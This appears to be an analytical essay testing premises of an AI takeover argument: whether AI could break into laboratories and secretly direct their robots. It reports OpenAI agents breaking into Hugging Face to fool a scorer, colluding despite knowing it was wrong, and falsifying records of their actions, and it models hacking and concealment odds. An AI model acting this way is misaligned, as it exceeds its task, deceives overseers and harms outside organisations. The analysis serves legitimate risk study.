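In July, OpenAI said the models had been looking for the test's solutions, Paubox reports. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks as instructed. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them, and they sought Hugging Face's private data to learn how to fool it. No such scorer existed, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

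The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

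The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence for the first premise than the Shanghai experiments, in which the agents stayed inside a cluster that the researchers had asked them to manage. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers, but only for a test score, which is a narrow goal. One leading agent had others search for a link between Hugging Face and the test, and when they found none, it seems to have lost interest in the attack.

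No agent is reported to have copied its weights out of OpenAI, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far the intrusion went. Agents did gain administrator access to a software store inside OpenAI, which shows that they can reach at least some of a developer's own systems. However, a software store should not contain a company's most valuable weights.

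#### How well the defenders did

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, so its defences worked to some extent. But the agents could move freely through its systems for most of a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face was also lucky that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen a long way before Hugging Face locked any of them out, and nobody knows whether it could have removed all 700 agents if they had all still been running.

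The agents did little to hide from people. Many of them worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, but where the investigators could see a reason, it was to deceive the scorer. When their access ended, some waited for it to come back, and one posted a message telling the others that a password no longer worked. An AI that needed a laboratory for several weeks would have much more reason to hide, and a superintelligent one would presumably be much better at it.

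OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to understand what had happened. The agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to a later article in Fortune (2026).

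There were other cases that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This takes little skill, so these cases are better evidence about the models' restraint than about their hacking ability.

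### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Some people accept this evidence but doubt that a superintelligent AI could break into any laboratory it chose. An organisation can use the same kind of model as an attacker to find its own flaws and repair them. If defenders get the best models first, they could fix most flaws before anyone exploits them.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up repair. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. AI also helped Hugging Face to detect its intruders. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000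 recorded events in hours, when this would normally have taken days.

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers approved defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions. The head start may be short. The Decoder reports that open-weight models have matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had four months earlier. At AISI's estimated rate of improvement, hacking ability less than doubles in four months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat closed models' big jumps in the spring of 2026, in which case defenders would have longer.

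Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI crashes a computer by mistake loses one attempt, but a defender whose AI does so may have stopped the organisation's work, so a careful manager will want a person to approve each change. Commercial models' safeguards also blocked Hugging Face's first attempts to analyse the attack, because its requests contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

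In September 2026, the NCSC had seen software makers repair flaws at a record rate but no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), but it said the attackers were using no new kinds of weakness. So far, AI seems mainly to make it faster and cheaper to attack organisations that have neglected basic precautions. The attackers are people with ordinary tools, and most of them probably don't have a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

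AISI found that models do better at hacking the more tokens they use. Drew Breunig argues that if this continues, a defender will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (reported in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). A rich company could afford to do this for its most important software, but a university laboratory probably couldn't do it for every instrument.

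A simple calculation shows how thorough the defender has to be. Suppose that a network has 20 flaws, that any one of them is enough to let an intruder in, and that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each. If the defender has already repaired 90% of them at random, each flaw has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of being both unrepaired and found. The attacker's chance of getting in is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

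Repairing 90% of the flaws still leaves this network more likely than not to be broken into, while repairing 99% lowers the chance to about 10%.

The calculation overstates the risk if the attacker and defender use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. If the defender has repaired 90% of flaws and the attacker has only a 10% chance of finding each flaw that the defender's model missed, the chance of a break-in is about 18% instead of 64%. This reduction in risk is the best argument for giving defenders early access to new models.

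But this defence works only if the attacker's model is no better than the defender's, and the takeover argument concerns an AI better than anything the defenders have. Such an AI could find flaws that their models had missed. The defenders could use copies of the superintelligent AI itself, but they would have to trust those copies to work against the original. The Hugging Face agents readily helped one another, even with something they knew was wrong. Wijk and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view. They found no lies, but could not rule them out.

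Security patches also protect only the organisations that install them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching that quickly is hard for a laboratory whose instruments come from different decades and run on PCs with the manufacturer's own software. The manufacturer may no longer issue patches, and staff may not want to restart a computer in the middle of an experiment. Many laboratories are therefore probably easier to break into than the software companies that get the newest defensive tools, though the laboratories' most fragile machines may not be directly connected to the internet.

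Defenders can respond to an attack while it is happening, which doesn't depend on finding flaws. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests in which an automated defender changed a network's settings during an attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. The company has an interest in that result, and its attackers were presumably far weaker than a superintelligent AI. But the range of outcomes shows how much a test with no active defender, such as Zero Energy, may leave out.

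### Any laboratory, or one of many

The takeover argument only requires that the AI could break into a few laboratories with the right equipment, not into any networked laboratory. If 50 such laboratories existed and the AI had an independent 5% chance of entering each, its chance of entering at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Existing models already break into networks that are probably better defended than many laboratories, so 5% looks far too low for a superintelligent AI.

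The attempts would not be independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders. Suppose that each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the AI and ending its campaign. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of ending the campaign, so the AI's chance of eventually getting in is 5 ÷ 14.5, or about 34%. A low chance of detection per attempt can therefore protect laboratories that would individually be easy to enter. This protection weakens quickly as the attacker improves. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the AI's chance of eventually getting in would be about 91%.

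A laboratory can also disconnect its equipment from every outside network. The AI then can't hack in remotely, though it might still persuade somebody to carry a file inside. Disconnecting would hurt a cloud lab's business because its customers order experiments over the internet. Cloud labs are also among the laboratories that would be most useful to an AI that can't do physical work itself.

An intruder also has to keep its access until its work is done. The intruders at Hugging Face stayed for about three days, but a series of experiments could take weeks. AISI's published ranges have not tested whether a model can keep its access while people hunt for it, though the institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

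## How much laboratory work computers can direct without people

An AI that breaks into a laboratory's network controls only the work that the computers there direct. The fifth premise of the takeover argument is that computers direct enough of a laboratory's work that whoever controls them controls the work. This is almost true of a few laboratories, but in most laboratories people still do nearly every step by hand.

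Laboratories need people to make decisions, such as whether to accept an order, and to do physical jobs, such as refilling a bottle. An intruder in the software might be able to take over some of the decisions, but it can't do those physical jobs.

### Four kinds of laboratory

In a conventional laboratory, researchers work at benches and may have a few robots. The most common kind is the liquid handler, which moves measured amounts of liquid between small containers. Each robot does one part of the job, and then a person carries the samples to the next machine. Many of the robots get little use. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* says that anyone who visits a few biology laboratories will see some standing idle.

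A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that runs experiments ordered remotely by customers. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how an order works. The customer sets up a profile with an affiliation and payment details, then plans the experiment in the provider's software, which translates the plan into instructions for the machines. The materials come from the customer, another supplier or the provider's own stock. Robots then run the experiment, and the customer can often follow the data almost live and make changes during the run. Afterward the customer receives a report and sometimes a parcel containing what the experiment produced.

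In a self-driving lab, such as the Canadian one that tests how steel corrodes, software chooses the next experiment. Whether a lab is self-driving doesn't depend on who may use it, and Carnegie Mellon University, which has its own cloud lab, says that adding AI can make a cloud lab self-driving. Brockmann and colleagues note that neither "self-driving lab" nor "cloud lab" has an agreed definition, and some people use the terms interchangeably.

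A large automated foundry, often called a bio-foundry, is a central plant that carries out particular steps in designing and making biological systems. Its customers are more likely than those of a cloud lab to want a physical product rather than measurements.

The usual division of labour looks like this, though individual laboratories differ.

| Type | Who chooses the experiments | Who loads materials | Who repairs machines | Who approves orders | Who ships products |
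|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory with some robots | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers or the manufacturer's engineers | The head of the laboratory | Researchers, if anything leaves at all |
| Cloud lab | Remote customers | The provider's technicians | The provider's engineers | The provider's staff | The provider's staff, though many customers receive only data |
| Self-driving lab | Software, within aims that people set | Researchers or technicians, in batches | Researchers, sometimes after a remote alert | Researchers, who set the aims and limits | Researchers, though samples usually stay on site |
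| Large automated foundry | Customers and the foundry's scientists | Technicians | In-house engineers | Managers and scientists | Shipping staff |

Getting an order approved at a cloud lab takes several steps. At the one run by the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, customers first submit a protocol and receive a feasibility report and a price. The company's engineers may then have to help write the experiment in its own software and check that the instruments can perform it. Cloud lab providers also check who their customers are, some more thoroughly than others.

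### GPT-5's six months in a robotic laboratory

The most fully documented case of a language model directing a robotic laboratory is a project that OpenAI and Ginkgo announced in February 2026. The main account is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. In this method, people break cells open and mix their contents with DNA and other ingredients, and the mixture makes the protein that the DNA encodes. The ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials. The team used a glowing protein that is easy to measure and is a standard benchmark.

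GPT-5 designed the mixtures in batches, each filling a plate with 384 small wells. A checking program rejected any design that the laboratory could not physically carry out. Ginkgo's software turned the rest into instructions. Robotic arms and a track moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next batch. This cycle ran six times in six months.

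The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous published record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds, so the larger totals apparently include other runs.

Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared supplies and loaded and unloaded them. That fairly describes a normal day, but people did much more over the six months. Ginkgo's staff wrote every program the robots ran, and GPT-5 only supplied recipes within limits the staff had set. People grew the bacteria and prepared the cell extract, and an outside company produced the DNA in bulk. Early in the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from identical mixtures showed a variation of more than 40% on some plates.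 People then tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.

GPT-5 also suggested ingredients that the laboratory didn't have. The team had it rank its suggestions, and people then bought the ones that suppliers sold. Suppliers didn't sell most of the enzymes it suggested, so the laboratory never tested them.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving was GPT-5's doing. The results improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the web, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. But people had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. The $422 figure comes from small tubes, a format that people handled manually and that the earlier study had also used. In the robots' own plates, the same recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein. (Other recipes did better there.)

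Only 2 of GPT-5's 480 plates had a fundamental flaw. In one, an error in converting units left only two sugars in each well, so the plate made no protein. There were so few flawed plates partly because the checking program had already rejected designs that broke its rules. To allow for those rejections, GPT-5 was asked for twice as many designs as the team needed.

For the fifth premise, the project shows that a model can choose what a robotic laboratory tests for months at a time and make good use of the results, but it is weaker evidence that a model can run the laboratory itself. OpenAI acknowledges that experienced people were still needed to improve the procedures and handle the materials, and that the work covered one protein and one production system. However, Smith and colleagues deliberately kept GPT-5 from writing the robots' programs so that it would concentrate on the biology.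 Their results therefore don't show whether it could have written them.

### Agents that program the robots

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests that skill directly. Most of the team work at SecureBio, a biosecurity group in Massachusetts. In one task, an agent must write a program that makes a cheap liquid handler carry out a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA. The agent can look things up online and try its program in the manufacturer's simulator. Software then checks whether the program measures out the right volumes, moves the right liquids and heats them correctly. The benchmark also includes a DNA-design task whose methods could be used for harmful as well as useful ends.

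Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs. Nine human experts averaged 0.20 out of 1. They had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of practice with the programming language, but they had only five hours, could not use AI, and did not need experience with this robot. An engineer who programs the robot every week would surely have done much better. The comparison mostly shows how quickly a model can learn to use an unfamiliar machine from its public documentation, which would help an intruder in a laboratory with many different instruments.

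Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real robot, using OpenAI's older o4-mini model. A human assistant showed the model webcam photographs of the robot's deck and told it which wells held which liquids. The assistant ran each program exactly as the model wrote it and passed back any error messages. The model usually fixed an error on the next try, and all three attempts produced the correct DNA. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, because a model that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20.

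The two studies suggest that people are losing one of the jobs they had in the Ginkgo project, at least where the procedure is simple and the robot is well documented. Ginkgo's systems can now connect to AI agents that write experimental protocols, according to Chowdhry in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*. The assistant in the ABC-Bench test had other jobs that no program could do, such as preparing the robot and its supplies. Afterwards, people had to grow cells containing the new DNA and have it sequenced to find out whether the procedure had worked.

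### What stops a robotic line

The A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, makes and tests new materials around the clock. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops. A graduate student then gets an email and a message, looks at the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

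If a student can solve a problem from bed, the solution must be something that the laboratory's software can do, and an AI in control of that software could presumably do it too. A spill or an empty container is different, because somebody has to go in. Better engineering makes such stoppages rarer. Suppose that a line makes 1,000 movements a day and that one movement in 10,000 ends in a problem that needs human hands. The chance of getting through a week without one is

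0.9999⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%,

and the chance of getting through four weeks is about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a line that seems very reliable to its owners may still be unable to run for a month by itself.

Manual steps also limit speed. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If robots did nine tenths of a project at that speed and people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace, the whole project would be only about nine times as fast. Some steps take a fixed time no matter who or what directs them. Most of the mixtures in the Ginkgo project had to sit for 20 hours, and when the laboratory was busy they sometimes waited up to 30.

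Cloud labs have similar gaps. Brockmann and colleagues note that cloud labs can't perform some techniques because they lack the necessary robots, and that remote monitoring is a poor substitute for a person checking an experiment often and spotting mistakes early. *The Lab Automation Startup Ecosystem* adds that most scientific instruments weren't designed to be controlled by software, and that many cloud labs still rely on technicians customers never see.

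Brockmann and colleagues also argue that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and foresee where it might fail. This is a barrier for an inexperienced person but probably a small one for a superintelligent AI, which would know the literature better than any scientist and could learn from each run. But it could learn only from what the instruments measured. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported making dozens of new materials, but they later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

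### How many laboratories are this automated

Biology appears to have far fewer than a hundred cloud labs open to paying customers, although the author Rob Reid has said on a podcast that there are "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud labs. A RAND survey in April 2025 found 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, most of which appear to be private companies' internal platforms that outside scientists could not use. In early 2026 only a handful of companies sold a general service, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. Strateos was moving towards installing its software at customers' own sites, and Emerald's contracts reportedly started at more than $250,000 a year.

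Other kinds of automated laboratory are more common. Brockmann and colleagues write that many countries have bio-foundries, and that cloud labs appeared first in the United States and Britain, then in China, Canada and Singapore. The number of self-driving labs depends on whether one counts robots, rooms or institutions. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik's consortium in Toronto, for example, has about 50 self-driving robots spread over several laboratories.

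More recent figures measure other things. R&D World compared 15 companies at a laboratory-automation conference in February 2026, but most of them sell software or equipment to laboratories, so the match with RAND's 15 is a coincidence. One of the companies, Atinary, had just opened self-driving labs in Boston. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) reports that 5% of laboratories used AI agents in full production. That is about six of the 113 professionals surveyed, and the company behind the survey sells software to laboratories. Still, the result suggests that full use of agents was rare in January 2026.

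The dispute over cloud labs is mainly about whether a malicious customer could misuse one. An AI that breaks in doesn't need a customer account, so a drug company's private robotic laboratory is also a possible target, even though it takes no outside orders. More than a handful of laboratories are therefore relevant to the takeover argument, though probably far fewer than have internet connections.

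This affects the fourth premise. If the AI has an independent 5% chance of entering each suitable laboratory, its chance of entering at least one falls from 92% with 50 laboratories to about 54% with 15 and about 23% with five. The number of laboratories matters much less for a very capable intruder. With a 50% chance at each laboratory, the AI would still have a 97% chance of entering at least one of five.

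### A robotic line and a student's bench

On a fully scheduled robotic line, software queues the jobs, moves the samples, runs the instruments and stores the results. No person touches the work between loading and unloading. Whoever controls the software decides what the line does next, as far as its instruments and the materials on its shelves allow, so the fifth premise is close to true here. GPT-5 had something like this control in Boston, with permission and within tight limits.

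The line still depends on technicians to refill its machines. If they realised that something was wrong and stopped, the work would end when the first essential supply ran out. But technicians at a busy site spend their day refilling whatever is on the schedule, and they may not know what each job is for. As long as nobody is suspicious, they follow the schedule just as the robots do. Needing staff is therefore a safeguard only if they notice that something is odd, though the work gives them regular chances to do so.

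An AI could get a lot done if it kept to a line's usual kind of work, because routine refills attract little attention from staff. If it needed the line to do something quite different, it would have to involve people who would want to know why. Someone has to choose a new ingredient, pay for it and have it delivered, and a new instrument can take months of planning.

In some university laboratories, a student does each step, from reading the plan and weighing out the ingredients to carrying samples between machines and writing down what happened. An AI that broke into the laboratory's computers could read the plans and data and perhaps alter them. But the student usually designed the experiment, or discussed it with a supervisor, and knows what it is for. The student might miss a small change to a number but would almost certainly notice a completely different experiment. The AI could influence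 such a laboratory but not control it, so the fifth premise is false here.

Far more laboratories resemble the student's bench than the robotic line, but the AI needs only a few suitable ones and would look for the most automated. Those would also need the right equipment for its purpose, and a line built to test recipes for one protein has few other uses.

### More robots, and the staff they still need

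Investors and governments are paying for more automation. *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery* (Dotson, 2026) describes a Chinese company whose platform lets both AI agents and researchers set up experiments, send them to robotic laboratories and receive the results in a form software can read. The company plans to test more than 10,000 protein designs for an open competition. The $200 million it raised in November brought its total to $600 million. In October, Multiply Labs raised $75 million for robots that help manufacture drugs (Deutscher, 2026, *Multiply Labs raises $75M to optimize pharmaceutical manufacturing with robots*). R&D World lists a $45 million round for Automata, which makes laboratory-automation equipment and software. *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* (Evans and Desai, 2026) mentions two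 earlier, larger rounds, $300 million for Periodic Labs and $235 million for Lila Sciences.

*How AI-Powered Cloud Laboratories Are Revolutionizing Scientific Discovery* reports that the US National Science Foundation has committed up to $100 million to a network of cloud labs that AI can program. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is building autonomous laboratories, which it describes in *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026). Companies are also buying such systems. The drug maker Novo used to send research to Ginkgo, which is now building an autonomous laboratory inside Novo's site in Massachusetts.

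The three 2026 rounds total $320 million, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on computers. OpenAI alone committed to about $50 billion of computing power for the same year, more than 150 times as much. The models that could direct a laboratory are therefore likely to improve much faster than the number of laboratories they could direct will grow.

The range of work that robots can do is also growing slowly, often one instrument at a time. In October 2026, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that its cell-imaging machine was being added to Nebula, Ginkgo's automated laboratory. Each addition makes new experiments possible, but people have to install the machine, connect it to the software, and keep it supplied and working.

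Cost explains much of what remains manual. A robot pays for itself when it repeats a job thousands of times, as in the Ginkgo project, but a job that comes up twice a year is cheaper to leave to a person. Ross King, who builds robots that do science, has admitted that a student would probably have been cheaper than one of his earlier machines. He expects his newest, Genesis, to eventually cost no more than a tenth as much as human labour. If he is right, machines will take over more of the routine work, but rare and awkward jobs, such as clearing a jammed rack or cleaning up a spilled sample, will be the last to be automated.

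An AI that wanted to operate without people might be willing to automate every laboratory task, even those a technician could do more cheaply. But it would first need people to build, deliver and install the extra machines.

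## What seizing a control computer does and does not give

Taking control of a laboratory's computers can mean four different things. The intruder may be able to read the laboratory's data, stop or damage the equipment, make the equipment do work of the intruder's choosing without the owners noticing (covert direction), or keep possession of the laboratory after the owners have noticed and want it back.

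The takeover argument requires the AI to direct a laboratory's equipment secretly. An AI that only reads data may learn a great deal, but it makes nothing, and one that only damages equipment leaves less of it to use. The AI could threaten damage to extort money, as criminals do, but it could do that to any company with valuable computers. Keeping control after being discovered matters only if the work takes longer than the AI can hide it.

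Damaging equipment is also much easier than using it. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, and that each of the intruder's commands has a 90% chance of doing what the intruder expects. The chance that all 20 work is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

An intruder who wants a particular product will fail 88% of the time, spoiling the batch. A more capable intruder, who gets each step right 99% of the time, raises the chance of a good product from 12% to 82%. The intruder can also watch the results and correct its mistakes, though each failed attempt uses up materials and gives the staff a reason for suspicion.

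### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, the malicious program that one reader brought up in reply to MIRI's request, attacked a plant at Natanz in Iran, where fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich uranium. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This type of centrifuge often broke anyway, but not usually in such numbers. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, so it lost roughly one in nine, not the fifth that the reader mentioned.

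According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an early version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, took over the monitoring system without the operators knowing they were under attack. It interfered with six of the 18 groups in a module of 2,952 centrifuges, or about 984 machines. The institute does not know why the attackers left the other twelve groups alone, but notes that an attack on this scale could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. If that was the reason, the attackers accepted less damage in exchange for secrecy.

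Even outside experts found it hard to tell the Stuxnet attack from ordinary breakdowns. When international inspectors reported an unexplained halt in enrichment in November 2010, Albright, Stricker and Walrond could only ask in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) whether Stuxnet had caused it.

According to the Iran Times, the institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's centrifuge programme but had not stopped it or slowed the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges, but it may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total, so it could not absorb such losses indefinitely.

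The attackers could not have used Natanz to make something for themselves. Its centrifuges only enrich uranium, and different commands could mainly have changed how well they did it. Any uranium they enriched would have stayed in a guarded Iranian building.

Stuxnet does show that an outsider can command a plant's machines for long periods while the people there believe all is well, which is half of covert direction. This took preparation, and CBS News reports that the designers had highly detailed knowledge of the centrifuges and how they were connected. An AI would need similar knowledge of each laboratory it wanted to direct, so the ability to read a laboratory's data matters even though reading data doesn't move any equipment. Public documentation would help with common commercial robots, but the AI would have to learn about home-made equipment and unwritten habits at the laboratory itself.

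NotPetya, a malicious program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, was a much cruder attack. It made the computers it reached unusable. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attack halted production at the drug maker Merck, which had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from a US government stockpile to fill orders. Merck seems to have been an accidental victim.

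NotPetya disabled the computers that would have had to direct production at Merck's factories, so nobody could have used it to make a chosen drug there. An intruder who left those computers running would still have needed the right ingredients on site and a way to get each batch past the staff who test it before it leaves.

| Case | Did the intruder or AI stop or damage equipment? | Did it direct useful physical work? | Did the owners know? |
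|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet at Natanz | Yes | No | Not for a long time |
| NotPetya at Merck | Yes | No | Yes, almost at once |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | No | Not for most of a weekend |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | No | Yes | Yes, they had invited it |

There seems to be no well-documented case of an intruder doing useful work with a factory or laboratory while hiding from its owners. Stuxnet did hide from the owners, but GPT-5 had the owners' help when it did useful work.

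Criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and some owners take months to notice. But computing uses no raw materials and its product leaves over the network, whereas a laboratory job uses up ingredients and leaves behind an object that somebody has to collect, store or throw away.

### AI systems and industrial equipment

AI models have improved quickly at reaching industrial equipment in tests. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to help defenders prepare. They estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The researchers had built tools for the model beforehand, so this is better evidence of how much AI can speed up experts than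 of what it can do alone.

AISI tests models working alone on Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past three. Claude Mythos Preview also failed in April, but AISI notes that it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about how it would handle industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

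By October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen had set leading AI models eight goals in a laboratory built for testing attacks on industrial equipment. The models met all eight and moved a real robot arm within minutes, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). The laboratory was isolated from outside networks, and the models did not know its systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that once the models had a foothold at the edge of the network, they needed just over 16 minutes to reach the part that controls the equipment.

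*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could plan attacks, rather than carry them out. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, and the best foreign one in 36.2%.

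If each attempt were independent, a model with a 36.2% success rate would have an 89% chance of producing at least one good plan in five tries. The model can repeat the planning without risk, but not the attack itself. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, Sabin notes, so even a failed attack may disrupt the plant. The Toronto worm could keep returning to a computer that had resisted it, but an intruder that wants to control a machine and keep it working normally gets fewer tries.

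These results make it hard to argue that control computers are too obscure or specialised for an AI to operate. They are weaker evidence that an AI could direct a laboratory covertly. Moving a robot arm once is one correct step, but a useful experiment may need thousands in the right order, with the right materials in place, and people who know the laboratory might notice it.

### Connected instruments

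Laboratory security researchers think safeguards have not kept up with automation. Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues (2023), in *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories*, warn that even laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are increasingly connected. Cyberbiosecurity combines computer security with the prevention of biological accidents and misuse. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* argues that networked instruments create risks that neither discipline's rules adequately cover alone. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, make a similar point about automated biology laboratories, the most advanced of which combine remote operation with limited human oversight.

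*Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety relies on people being present at critical moments to judge what is happening and step in. A person at the bench guards against both accidents and intruders, even if nobody planned it that way. A laboratory that runs without staff at night loses both protections unless it deliberately replaces them.

The newest high-containment laboratories keep their networks cut off from the public internet, according to the review *Cyber-biological convergence*. In the chemistry system described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, laboratory services check and log every request from the AI agent, and nothing runs until a researcher has approved the series of experiments and switched it on. The agent can't change the limits the researcher set. These restrictions would still bind an intruder that took over only the agent, but not one that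 took over the computers running the checking services.

In the same project, the agent ranked several chemicals by how well they worked, and the researchers got the same ranking when they analysed the measurements separately. This kind of check would expose an agent that misreported its results, but not false measurements, which are closer to what the operators at Natanz saw on their screens.

### Cutting the power

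An obvious objection to this scenario is that a laboratory's owners can cut the power, unplug the machines or tell suppliers to stop delivering without first regaining control of the computers.

Once the owners have decided to act, the objection is very strong. An AI that controlled the building's electronic locks might delay them, but probably not for long. To keep the laboratory for weeks, it would need guards, robots, or a threat serious enough to keep the owners away. If it already had those, it would have much of the physical power the laboratory was supposed to provide. The argument is therefore close to circular if it requires the AI to openly hold a laboratory against its owners.

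Owners may hesitate to cut the power because doing so can ruin months of experiments, and a manager who has seen one strange job in the queue will probably investigate before closing the building. But a laboratory can stop work more easily than a hospital or a power station, and a delay of a few days helps the AI only if it has nearly finished.

Defenders of the scenario can reply that nobody cuts the power to a laboratory that seems to be working normally. Covert direction is meant to avoid giving the owners a reason. The argument then turns on how long the AI can go unnoticed. Suppose that the staff have a 2% chance of noticing on any given day. The AI has a 55% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, but for 180 days, about as long as GPT-5's project at Ginkgo, the chance is

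0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 3%.

If the AI is careful enough to cut the daily risk to 0.2%, its chance of lasting 180 days rises to 70%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show why the AI's skill at concealment would matter so much, and why a one-month plan is far safer for it than a six-month one.

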